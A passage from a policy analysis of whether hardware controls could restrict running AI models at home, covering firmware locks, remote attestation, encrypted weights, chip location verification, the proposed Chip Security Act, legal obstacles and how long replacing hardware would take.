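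For home computers, it matters more whether one person who defeats a control makes it easier for everyone else to do so. Rohlf (2024) argues that the cost of defeating a control should grow at least in proportion to the number of devices. If each chip has its own secret key and an attacker has to extract it with special equipment, defeating a thousand chips takes about a thousand times as much work. If all the chips share a software flaw, one skilled person can find it and everyone else can download the result. A firmware lock on cards that people already own would probably be open to this kind of attack, because every card of the same model would run the same code.

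The makers could repair the flaw with another update, but people who had already removed the lock would have good reason to refuse it. Aarne and Petrie add that commercial chip developers usually compromise on security testing because they hurry to release products before their competitors. Any resulting flaws in the chip itself are permanent.

### Locked phones, and what they show about other devices

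Phones are the best evidence that a maker can lock a device after selling it. Since 2013, Apple has let owners lock a lost iPhone remotely, and a thief who erases the phone still can't activate it without the owner's password. Some lenders lock phones when buyers miss their payments. Samsung went further in December 2016, after recalling the Galaxy Note 7 because its batteries were catching fire. Owners had already returned more than 93 percent of the phones in the United States, and Samsung released an update that stopped the rest from charging. The carrier Verizon at first refused to distribute the update because some customers might have had no other phone in an emergency, but it gave in a few weeks later.

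These examples, together with the makers' signing keys, are strong evidence that locks are technically possible. Rohlf also accepts that the iPhone's Secure Enclave, which protects the phone's keys, has largely resisted attack in recent years. He doubts that this success would carry over to export controls, because a government would invest far more in defeating them than anyone invests in unlocking iPhones. That objection is weaker for home inference, where the likely opponents are hobbyists.

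The bigger differences between phones and graphics cards are in how people use them. A phone is of little use without a network connection, so it regularly contacts servers that can send it a lock command. Most owners want the lock because it protects against theft. The lock also disables the whole phone, so it doesn't have to detect what the owner is doing. A graphics card has no network connection of its own, and its owner gains nothing from a lock on inference.

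The table applies this comparison to the main classes of hardware that can run models at home.

| Device class | How a lock would arrive | What would hold it in place | Who would probably stay unlocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia gaming cards with regular driver support | Driver updates, or a video BIOS update that the owner installs | Signed firmware, with rollback protection on at least some cards | Owners of offline or dedicated machines, and anyone who keeps an old driver |
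| Nvidia GTX 900 and GTX 10 cards | Security updates, planned until October 2028 | Signed firmware | Most owners after 2028 |
| AMD gaming cards | Driver updates | Signed firmware, but not the open-source Linux driver | The same groups as for Nvidia, and many Linux users |
| Apple silicon Macs | macOS updates | Apple's approval of each installation | Owners who stay on an old version of macOS |
| Intel Macs with AMD graphics | The remaining security updates | Apple's checks on Macs with a T2 chip, little on others | Most owners once updates end |
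| Ordinary PC processors | BIOS and operating system updates | Signed processor firmware | Anyone who keeps the old BIOS and operating system |
| Used data-center cards | Driver updates that the owner chooses to install | Signed firmware, with apparent rollback protection on the H100 | Most owners, since many of these machines do nothing else |

Apple silicon Macs come closest to phones. Apple controls the whole update, most owners install it, and the theft lock already works on these machines. But to block inference, Apple would have to recognize it or disable the entire Mac. It would also have to exempt its own software, because macOS runs language models on the GPU and other parts of the chip for features such as summarizing text.

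A lock shipped in a driver update would probably reach people who play the latest online games, because they need new drivers. Someone who runs models on a server with four used RTX 3090s doesn't need new drivers and could avoid the lock, though that server can do far more inference than a gamer's PC.

A processor lock would be the bluntest kind. Intel came close in early 2022, when updates to PC motherboards turned off AVX-512, a set of instructions that speeds up AI and other mathematics, on its newest desktop processors. Intel had never officially supported the feature on those chips, and owners who didn't update their BIOS could still use it. Intel later disabled it permanently in newly made chips. But a processor without AVX-512 can still run a language model using ordinary instructions, including multiplication, which no update can remove.

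## What can remote attestation prove, and what can it block?

Remote attestation lets a remote party, the *verifier*, check signed evidence from a machine and refuse to deal with it if the evidence is wrong or missing. It does not itself restrict what the chip does. An owner can defeat a firmware lock by never installing it, but an owner who skips attestation doesn't get whatever the verifier is offering. Attestation can therefore control access to online services and to models whose weights are still secret, but it has almost no effect on a model that people have already downloaded.

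### One exchange, step by step

Suppose a hospital wants to process patient records on a rented server, and first wants evidence that the server contains a genuine Nvidia H100 with unaltered firmware. A post on Nvidia's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, sets out the sequence for the H100's generation:

1. The hospital's software, acting as the verifier, sends the server a *nonce*, a large random number that it has never used before.
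2. The driver passes the nonce to a small control processor inside the GPU.
3. That processor returns a signed report containing the nonce and a set of *measurements*. A measurement is a short fingerprint computed from a piece of code, and changing a single bit of the code produces a completely different fingerprint.
4. The server also sends the GPU's certificate, in which Nvidia vouches for that chip's public key.
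5. The verifier follows the chain of signatures from the certificate back to Nvidia and checks that Nvidia has not revoked it.
6. The verifier uses the chip's public key to check the signature on the report, and confirms that the nonce is the one it sent. This rules out an old report that someone saved and sent again.
7. The verifier compares the measurements with Nvidia's reference values for genuine versions of the driver and firmware.

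According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), Nvidia fuses a secret signing key into each GPU, and Secure Boot prevents an owner from loading altered firmware that would sign false measurements.

A verifier can also leave the checking to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, which returns a signed result. Nvidia's *Introduction* to the service discloses that it collects the IP address and unique identity of each GPU it checks. Nvidia could use these records to list chips and their rough locations, but the list would include only chips whose operators chose to attest.

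### Which devices can attest

NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* describes the attestation process as identical for data-center GPUs of the H100's generation, Hopper, and the next one, Blackwell. Fleet Intelligence, the company's monitoring service for data centers, monitors Hopper chips but offers attestation only for Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin generation.

Only some Blackwell chips support remote attestation. The GeForce RTX 5090 is a Blackwell chip, but NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, a list of hardware for running protected workloads, includes no GeForce cards. The DGX Spark also has a Blackwell GPU, but a reply in the forum thread *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10* confirms that it lacks the protected mode that attestation depends on.

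AMD's server CPUs can attest to a protected virtual machine, but this evidence covers the CPU and its memory, not a Radeon gaming card in the same computer. Apple's attestation for managed Macs doesn't list the programs the user runs, so a Mac running a local language model could produce the same evidence as one running a spreadsheet.

### Three things a verifier may want to know

Attestation is best at showing that a chip is genuine. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe a case in which this would have helped. US prosecutors allege that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China, and that the scheme used non-working replicas to fool inspectors. The replicas carried manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers and stood in for servers that had already gone to China. A replica without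 a working chip could not have signed a fresh nonce.

Showing which software a machine runs takes more than the GPU, which measures its own firmware and driver but not the model. The server also needs a CPU with a trusted execution environment, which can measure the whole virtual machine that loads the weights. Nertney and Mandakolathur specify Intel CPUs with TDX or AMD CPUs with SEV, both of which are server technologies. Even if Nvidia enabled attestation on gaming cards, most gaming PCs would still lack such a CPU.

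A measurement also identifies code without showing what it will do. If the approved software includes an ordinary Python installation, the user can pass attestation and then load any model. To restrict inference, the approved program has to be narrow enough to load only certain weights.

The protected mode can also conflict with other kinds of monitoring. Nvidia turns off the GPU's performance counters in this mode because they could reveal what a customer is doing. The cheapest licensing design that Ansari describes relies on those counters, so a regulator who wanted both would need Nvidia to change how the mode works.

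No attestation report can show that other machines aren't doing something forbidden. If a company proves that its ten registered servers run only approved software, it could still have an eleventh server in another building, and more reports from the first ten would not reveal it. Scher and Thiergart consider it difficult to monitor all copies of a deployed model because inspectors have to know about all the inference. They consider it more promising to keep the weights inside a data center and monitor it closely, which is possible only while the weights are secret.

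The verifier therefore can't tell why an unregistered machine sends no report. The machine might be broken, switched off, in a warehouse, or running a forbidden model. If chips were registered, the verifier could ask the owner why a chip had stopped reporting, but no such registry covers gaming cards.

### Refusing machines that do not attest

Attestation can still put pressure on owners who want something from the verifier. Since 2021, the online game *Valorant* has required players on Windows 11 to have a trusted platform module and turn on Secure Boot. The publisher can't force anyone to change their PC's settings, but it can stop people from playing if they don't. An AI company could similarly refuse to serve machines that don't attest.

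Someone who has downloaded a model can run it without an online service, so a service's refusal has no direct effect on local inference. It could affect AI agents, which often need websites, email accounts or online shops to carry out a task. But those services receive only requests, and a shop couldn't use attestation to determine whether a person or a local model placed an order.

Refusing every PC that doesn't attest would also turn away customers with older or unusual computers. In 2023, Google engineers proposed Web Environment Integrity, which would have let websites request attestation of a visitor's browser and device. Critics objected that it could shut out independent browsers and operating systems, and Google dropped the proposal within months.

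### Weights that only approved machines can decrypt

A model's developer has more to withhold than a website does, because without the weights there is nothing to run. The developer could distribute the weights in encrypted form and release the key only to machines that attest:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and lets anyone download the file, which is useless without the key.
2. A server run by the developer holds the key and a policy. The policy might require an H100 or newer GPU in protected mode, a suitable CPU, and one particular inference program.
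3. A user starts that program in a protected virtual machine, which generates a temporary pair of keys and includes the public one in its attestation report.
4. The developer's server checks the report. If it satisfies the policy, the server encrypts the key to the weights with the temporary public key, so that only this virtual machine can read it.
5. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in protected memory and sends them to the GPU over an encrypted connection. The machine's owner can see only encrypted data.
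6. When the virtual machine shuts down, its temporary keys disappear. Starting the model again requires a new approval, which the developer can refuse.

NVIDIA already documents a way to release secrets to a server only after a verifier has approved the server's evidence, and it promotes attestation as a way for companies to protect valuable models from theft.

Encrypted weights would also allow controls that firmware locks can't provide, because the approved program handles the user's text. The program could limit how many tokens an agent generates, keep a log, or apply the same filters that AI companies use on their own websites, but it couldn't determine what a user intended.

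These restrictions can work only on models that developers haven't already published unencrypted. Anyone who downloaded Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a file that works without a key, and encrypting a new copy would not change the old ones. Many such files already exist. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) notes that the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025.

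Gomes nevertheless argues that attestation and other hardware controls could make it safer to distribute weights widely. He suggests, for example, limiting how much computing a chip can do for unattested work. This could restrict even published models, but only on chips that enforce the limit. Gomes acknowledges that older hardware would complicate the transition.

Developers would also need a reason to encrypt their weights. Almost no home computer could pass the attestation check, so a developer that encrypted would lose nearly all of its home users. Those who remained couldn't quantize or fine-tune the model unless the approved program allowed it. A competitor that published unencrypted weights would have neither disadvantage, and if its model were equally capable, encryption would no longer keep that capability off home computers.

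After a single leak, anyone could copy the decrypted weights to any computer. If each machine that receives the decryption key had a 1 in 100,000 chance of belonging to someone who manages to copy the weights, the chance of at least one leak would be about 1 percent with 1,000 machines and more than 99.99 percent with a million. Sending the key to a small number of data centers is therefore much safer than sending it to home computers would be, even if every machine had the right hardware.

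### What the designs promise about physical attacks

In 2025, researchers with physical access to the hardware defeated some trusted execution environments then in commercial use. Intel and AMD replied that they do not promise protection against such attacks. Nvidia similarly limits what its protected mode covers. Nertney and Mandakolathur list software attacks, "basic physical attacks" and the reinstallation of old software among the threats the mode addresses, but exclude "sophisticated physical attacks."

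These exclusions suit the product's intended market. A company that rents a cloud server mainly wants protection from other customers, hackers and curious employees, and the provider can lock the building. *Flashbots attestation verification now supports Google Cloud 'provenance checks'*, a post about software for checking such servers, concludes that users have to trust whoever hosts the machine.

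With a restriction on home inference, the person with physical access to the chip is also the person it is meant to restrain. Most owners would still have neither the skill nor the equipment to extract a key. In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), James Petrie points out that Nvidia's key is on the chip, where it is very small and difficult to remove. That is good protection for a secret that unlocks only one chip, but weaker protection for model weights, because one owner who succeeded could share them.

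Data centers can add other safeguards that aren't realistic for a home computer. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) proposes combining attestation with tamper-evident cameras and logged access controls, so that an outside auditor could check what the computers are running and who has touched them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could verify rules on data-center AI within a few years if they made a serious effort, partly by installing special-purpose verification hardware.

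### Checking where a chip is

A chip that can prove its identity can also help prove its location, which matters for export controls. Satellite positioning is poorly suited to this because the signals often can't get through a data center's walls and are easy to fake. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* compared several methods and found the most promising was measuring how long a chip takes to answer a message.

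The method works because no signal can travel faster than light. In optical fiber, light covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the message has to travel both ways, so:

*maximum distance in km = round-trip time in milliseconds × 100*

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, it must be within 200 km of that server. Each of several such *landmark servers* gives a circle that contains the chip, so the chip must be where the circles overlap. The chip signs each answer with its secret key, so another computer can't answer in its place.

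An unsigned technical outline, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, builds on the IAPS paper and adds practical details. A GPU usually can't communicate over the internet directly, so the computer's CPU relays its signed messages. Each landmark sends about 20 messages in a row and keeps the fastest response time, because congestion can only make a response slower. The outline cites research that located computers in Europe to within 100 km using 80 landmarks.

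A fast answer proves that a chip is nearby, but the owner can add delay, so a slow answer doesn't prove that the chip is far away (Alpay and Alpay, 2026, *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*).

Alpay and Alpay's measurements show how much the result depends on having landmarks close by. For a rented machine supposedly in Sofia, the smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km, which ruled out New York and Tokyo but not Reykjavik. For a rented B200, they used 169 volunteer-hosted measurement devices around the world and discarded one with a physically impossible reading. The rest placed the chip within 44 km of its claimed data center and ruled out all 11 false locations.

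Sources disagree about whether an owner can make a chip seem closer than it is. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, writes that attackers can add delay but not remove it, whereas Avellar and Grunewald warn that unusually fast private fiber links could reduce it. Both can be right, because no signal can travel faster than light, but the technical outline converts delays into distances based on the speed of ordinary internet connections, which are slower because they take detours. A chip on a faster, more direct link could then seem closer than it is. Using the light-speed limit instead avoids this error but gives larger circles of possible locations.

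Developers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the demonstration used servers from Google Cloud Run, a commercial cloud service, so a working system might not need its own network of landmarks. Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype rudimentary, but it shows that a chip sold without a location feature can gain one through software if it can already attest. They estimate that a full system would cost less than $1 million for firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmarks.

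Estimates of how precisely location checks can place a chip vary. *The Chip Security Act*, a web page that argues for a law requiring such checks, gives about 50 miles. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a CSET estimate of about 20 miles at best. Either is usually precise enough to identify the country, except near a border. Nvidia now has its own location check, which it plans to make compulsory for cloud providers outside the United States.

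Location checks work only while a chip is running and connected to the internet, so they would miss a chip diverted during shipping, as Avellar and Grunewald note. Scher and Thiergart write that anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying each chip by small physical differences instead of a stored key. Their method recognized GPUs with up to 100 percent accuracy in small tests.

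Alpay and Alpay tried a similar idea on an RTX 5090, a gaming card that has no attestation feature. Their program measured how long each part of the chip took to read from memory. The pattern barely changed during six hours at full load, and it always distinguished the card from an RTX Pro 6000. The two cards are different products, so the test doesn't show that the program could tell two RTX 5090s apart. Alpay and Alpay do cite earlier research that told apart other GPUs of the same model.

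Fingerprinting could therefore give some gaming cards an identity without new hardware. But someone would first have to record each card's pattern, and no one did so for the millions already sold. Owners could also refuse to run the fingerprinting program.

Home internet connections would also make the location estimate less precise. If the connection between a house and its internet provider adds 10 milliseconds to the round trip, the radius of every circle grows by 1,000 km. Even an exact address would not show whether the card was running a game or a language model.

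## What do laws and chipmakers' commitments cover today?

Location checks are the hardware control closest to becoming law. Congressional leaders have agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual US defense bill. It would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to verify that AI chips sold abroad have not ended up in China or another prohibited country. The Act would not limit what anyone runs on a chip, and its most detailed recent text does not cover gaming cards, Macs or any chip inside the United States.

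### From a separate bill to the defense bill

Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, introduced the bill on May 15, 2025. Senator Tom Cotton sponsored a companion bill, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorses it.

The central requirement became looser over the next year. An August amendment (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) required a mechanism that "permits location verification" before anyone could export a covered chip. The June 2026 version requires a mechanism that can reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. An auditor's visit to the data center to count the chips could meet that standard. In July 2025, the *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) had already listed such visits as a "chip security mechanism."

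The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Chip Security Act on March 26, 2026. According to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), committee chair Brian Mast wanted confidence that exported chips would not reach the Chinese military. Huizenga presented the bill as a way to spread the best existing security practices and carry out recommendations from the Trump administration's AI plan.

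In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the Senate's defense bill would include the Chip Security Act, along with the AI Overwatch Act, which would restrict chip sales to China, and the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Attaching a measure to the defense bill greatly improves its chances of becoming law, because Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill, as Cooper and Burke (2026) note in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*.

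Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed, and he gave it on December 3, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), reported that Scott had not signaled support for the measures before.

The combined bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated December 8 and still needed votes in both chambers and the president's signature. According to RIA Novosti's *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026), a Russian news report on the text, shipments of certain chips to China and Macao could not exceed half of shipments to customers in the United States. Commerce would also have to refuse all licenses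 to export the most advanced chips to companies from countries such as China, Russia and Iran. The report does not mention location checks.

In Faisal's summary of the Chip Security Act, written four days earlier, Commerce would still require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad. The June text is a good guide to how the Act would work, but the negotiators softened part of the MATCH Act and may have changed details of the Chip Security Act too.

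### What the June 2026 text requires

*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) sets deadlines for the Commerce Department. The dates below assume the defense bill becomes law in late December 2026.

| Time limit | What Commerce does | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | Reports to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose | July 2027 |
| 270 days | Publishes proposed regulations | September 2027 |
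| One year | Issues a final rule and requires the first mechanisms | December 2027 |
| Two years, then every year for three years | Assesses whether the mechanisms need improving | December 2028 to December 2031 |
| Up to two years after an assessment | May require enhanced mechanisms | Up to December 2030 after the first assessment |

If each annual assessment starts its own two-year period, Commerce could still be adding enhanced mechanisms in December 2033.

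The first mechanisms Commerce requires would have to use techniques that are feasible on the day the bill becomes law. Commerce could choose among on-site audits, statements from a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for, location checks, and other methods that give "significant confidence." It could also set different requirements for different regions and companies. An exporter might therefore comply without any new function on the chip.

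The wording also gives Commerce a lot of control over how strict the rule is. The March committee version required verification "to the maximum extent practicable" (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The June version requires it to the extent consistent with Commerce's own recommendations to Congress. If Commerce recommended only audits in its 210-day report, it would be hard to argue that the law required more.

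Rehman, who disclaims any legal experience, points out that the bill calls for "periodic" audits, and that a smuggler who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips back into place for the visit. Nuclear inspectors use random or short-notice visits for this reason. The June text doesn't oblige Commerce to require surprise audits, though it doesn't rule them out. Rehman also considers the deadlines far too long, but notes that Commerce is free to act sooner.

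Beyond the basic requirement, Commerce may keep a record of the location and current user of each covered chip abroad, and it may require designers, sellers and distributors to supply the information. It could thus build part of the chip registry that Aarne and Petrie propose for an international body. The final rule may also require companies to report failed checks or evidence of tampering. Violations would be punishable under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which carries prison terms of up to 20 years for willful offenses.

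### What the text leaves out

A list of *rules of construction*, which tell courts and officials how not to read a law, limits the amendment's reach. Nothing in it directs Commerce to:

- require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's capability or function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism," or that would meaningfully undermine its cybersecurity;
- require location checks that need physical changes to hardware;
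- apply the requirements to companies that only manufacture chips for others;
- require mechanisms on exported products that are not designed or marketed for AI data centers;
- apply any requirement to covered chips in the United States.

*Geofencing*, which would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area, would hinder the chip's function. So would an on-chip license that halts the chip when it expires, or a firmware lock on inference. Of the controls proposed for AI chips, remote attestation of a chip's identity and location fits the amendment best.

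These rules mean only that the amendment is not an instruction to require kill switches. They do not ban kill switches, and another rule in the list preserves whatever powers Commerce has under other laws. To disable chips, the department would need authority from outside the amendment.

The definitions also exclude consumer hardware. The amendment covers chips and computers in certain export-control categories, except all central processors and anything "not designed or marketed for use in a data center." It therefore doesn't cover the RTX 5090, even though that card was too powerful to be sold to China without a license when it launched in 2025. Commerce must also keep revising the definition so that it covers only data-center products.

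For the products it covers, the requirement applies when someone exports a chip, moves it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country. It doesn't apply to a chip that stays with the same user for the same purpose. Under export law, an in-country transfer includes a change of user. If a Malaysian cloud company sold its used H100s to another Malaysian company after the rule took effect, those chips would need a security mechanism, even if Nvidia had sold them in 2023.

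This is the only way the amendment could add a control to hardware already sold. An H100 could meet the requirement through software. An Nvidia A100, from the previous generation, has limited or no attestation, so its new owner might have to accept audits instead. In either case, the check would concern the chip's location, and the new owner could run any model on it.

### What the chip industry says and does

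The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia, AMD and other chip companies, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reports that the association has also argued that rushing unproven security features into law could make foreign customers trust American chips less. Other companies signed a letter backing the bill. One of them, GeoComply, sells location checks, so it could profit if the law required them.

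The claim that the mandates may be infeasible is weak for recent data-center chips. Foster told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had responded to the technical requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this." They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm the account. Foster also has an interest in making his bill look practical. But his account is supported by Nvidia's announcement in December 2025 of Fleet Intelligence, the monitoring service it now uses for location checks.

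In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's GPUs do not and should not have remote kill switches or backdoors (hidden ways into a system). He argued that any such feature would be a single point of failure that hackers could exploit. He also rejected a comparison with features for finding or erasing a phone remotely, because those are optional software that the owner controls.

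Nvidia first offered Fleet Intelligence to customers who wanted to monitor their own chips, which fitted that distinction. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would make the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. The tool lets these companies prove the identity and location of their chips when the US Commerce Department audits them. Nvidia will also continue to inspect some customers' sites in person.

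The check is now mandatory for these customers. A chip that fails to report still works, but Nvidia or Commerce can ask the company why it didn't report, and Nvidia can refuse to sell the company more chips.

Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. That is about 4 percent of the 2.6 million that TechInsights estimates the company shipped in 2022 alone. The new requirement will increase the number of GPUs covered, but it won't apply to gaming cards. Because it is a company policy, it is also easier to change than a law.

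The timing suggests Nvidia was responding to pressure. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) notes that the announcement came three days before chief executive Jensen Huang was due to testify in the Senate. At the hearing, Huang acknowledged that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to Faisal. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three chip bills, said at the hearing that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged."

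### China's objections and the risk of losing customers

China objected to tracking before any law required it. On July 31, 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to sell in China under US export rules. The regulator pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and to claims that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was already mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and Reber published his statement five days later.

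Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20, and in September 2025 they reportedly told large technology firms to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. When the Senate prepared to add the three chip bills to its defense bill in July 2026, the Chinese government denounced the bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

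These events give some support to the industry's argument that controls push buyers toward other suppliers. But they don't show how much of the shift was due to fear of tracking. China had been trying to replace American chips for years, and US export rules had already stopped Nvidia from selling its best products there. The argument matters more for countries that can still choose freely between American and Chinese chips, but there is little evidence about those buyers.

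Huizenga's amendment would require the Commerce Department to compare foreign chips with American ones every year, and would let it waive the requirements if they put an undue burden on US competitiveness and other conditions hold. To waive them, the department would have to give Congress at least 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. Supporters could fairly argue that a location check puts little burden on an honest buyer, but that may not reassure a buyer who fears a future American shutdown order.

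A lock on inference would give buyers a much stronger reason to switch suppliers than a location check does. If the lock applied only to Nvidia cards, someone who wanted to run a local model could buy a card from AMD or Intel. If it applied to every American chip, a foreign company could advertise an unlocked one.

### What authority a lock on sold devices would need

The Commerce Department's export powers cover goods that cross a border or are transferred abroad, along with some work by Americans that helps foreign military and weapons programs. Someone who buys a graphics card in Ohio and runs a model on it at home does none of these things. A general hardware restriction on home inference would therefore almost certainly need a new act of Congress.

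Regulating chip use through export law is legally awkward, even for data-center chips. On November 16, 2026, Commerce announced a rule on *remote access*, in which a customer rents chips in another country over the internet. The rule can limit inference because it governs who may use the chips, but it works through cloud companies and doesn't change the hardware. Nvidia supports the rule and wants Congress to give the rule "statutory authorization," which would strengthen its legal basis.

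An order to disable privately owned graphics cards under an old export or emergency law would face the same challenge as the US ban on bump stocks, which is that the agency lacked clear authority. In 2018 the government reclassified bump stocks, attachments that make rifles fire faster, as machine guns and told owners to destroy them or hand them in. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency behind the ban had gone beyond the law Congress wrote, but many owners had already complied by then.

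Congress would also have to decide whom to command. An order to chipmakers would have to require them to write and sign the lock. In 2016, the FBI obtained a similar court order requiring Apple to create software that would help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple argued that the court had no power to issue the order and that forcing it to write code violated its right to free speech. The FBI found another way into the phone and dropped the case, so no higher court ruled on either argument.

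If an order applied only to chipmakers, owners could still refuse the update. After Volkswagen admitted cheating on diesel emissions tests, German regulators ordered a software fix, and local authorities took some cars off the road when their owners refused it. They could do this because every car has a registered owner and a license plate. Graphics cards have neither, and American police generally need a warrant to search a home for one.

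A more limited law might cut off support without disabling the product. In 2024 the United States banned sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky, and later that year the ban extended to updates for existing customers. The Commerce Department said that people who kept using the software would face no penalty. This approach works for antivirus software because it quickly loses value without updates, but it would do little to restrict a computer used only to run downloaded models.

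American law would also cover only some of the chips already sold. Congress can give orders to Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Apple because they are American companies, but many owners of their chips live abroad. Britain's Computer Misuse Act makes it a crime to impair someone's computer without authorization, so a chipmaker that disabled British customers' cards on American orders might need a British law to protect it.

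### Objections from owners

The US Constitution requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that this applies to personal property as well as land. It is less clear whether putting a software lock on a graphics card counts as taking property. The owner would have a strong claim if the lock disabled the card entirely, but a weaker one if it blocked language models and still let the card run games, because courts often allow rules that reduce the value of property.

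Bump stock owners lost their claims for compensation partly because machine guns were already banned when they bought the devices. No comparable ban existed when graphics card owners bought their cards, so the government could not rely on that argument. At an assumed $500 per machine, compensating owners of the roughly 8 million to 52 million machines that can hold a 30-billion-parameter model would cost $4 billion to $26 billion. The American share would be smaller because some of those machines are outside the United States.

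Consumer law is a bigger obstacle for a chipmaker that acts without a government order. Apple agreed in 2020 to pay up to $500 million to settle an American class action over updates that slowed iPhones with worn batteries, and France fined it €25 million for failing to tell owners what the updates did. Sony also paid to settle a class action over the PlayStation 3 update that removed support for Linux. A law requiring the lock would give chipmakers a good defense against such claims, but customers could still blame them for the lock.

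The security objection is that a system able to disable millions of computers would attract attackers. Reber cited the Clipper chip, which the US government promoted in 1993 to encrypt phone calls while keeping a copy of the keys for the police. A researcher found a way around the government's access within about a year, and the project failed. Accidents are also a risk. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

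Part of this risk already exists, because a thief with a chipmaker's signing key could sign harmful firmware. A remote shutdown system would increase the risk by creating a second route to every device and giving more people access. A lock that works entirely on the device and accepts no remote commands would be safer, but the government could then change the lock's rules only through further updates.

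## How long would a rule on new chips take to matter?

If a law required every new graphics card and PC to have a built-in control on inference, it would probably take about 7 years for half of the machines that can run a good local model to have the control, and about 17 years for 90 percent to have it. These figures come from a simple model with assumed inputs. Other reasonable inputs give 5 to 10 years for half and 10 to 26 years for 90 percent.

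The delay has three parts: making the law, designing the chips, and waiting for people to stop using their old devices. Most published estimates are for data-center chips, for which the last part is much shorter.

### From a bill to the first compliant chip

If the Chip Security Act becomes law in December 2026, its first requirements would take effect about two and a half years after its sponsors introduced it. The Act is a fast case because it requires no new circuits and doesn't restrict what anyone runs. A law against home inference would probably meet much more opposition.

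CNAS estimated in January 2024 that leading firms could design secure enough on-chip controls in 18 months to 4 years. Ansari cites the same research for another 4 years to deploy them widely enough, for a total of 5.5 to 8 years. Both ranges are for data-center AI chips and count from when the firms start serious work.

There is little sign that the firms have started. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, an independent forecast, found no active flexHEG projects and describes progress as stalled. It estimates that chips able to resist a government's attacks could be in wide use 6 to 12 years after early 2026, if funding were plentiful and chipmakers cooperated. That includes 3 to 5 years to replace the chips in major data centers. To account for recent progress, the forecast subtracts a year from CNAS's development times, an adjustment it calls very uncertain.

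Petrie and Aarne allow 1 to 4 years to change all the leading chip designs. Nvidia doesn't publish its design schedules, but they cite reports that a major change takes about three years. Adding the circuits may be the easy part. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie calls it a standard procedure, because modern chips already contain many ready-made blocks from other companies. But a company can't add the circuits until its next chip design, which it must then test and manufacture.

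A control that uses circuits already in the chip could arrive much sooner. But it would be easier to defeat, as Nvidia's mining limiter showed.

The model below assumes a lead time of three years from the start of lawmaking until every new device complies. This is optimistic for a control that needs new circuits, because chipmakers would have to start designing them before the law is final. If they waited for the final rule, and lawmaking took as long as it has for the Chip Security Act, the lead time would be 3.5 to 6.5 years.

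The delay also depends on whether a government bans the *production* of chips without the control or only the *development* of new designs without it. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* describes the second option as the cheapest but very slow. It would be slow because companies could keep making old designs, as Nvidia has done with the RTX 3060.

### A simple model of replacement

Suppose that a share *r* of the old devices goes out of use each year, and that the whole fleet grows at a rate *g*. If every device sold after the deadline has the lock, then after *t* years:

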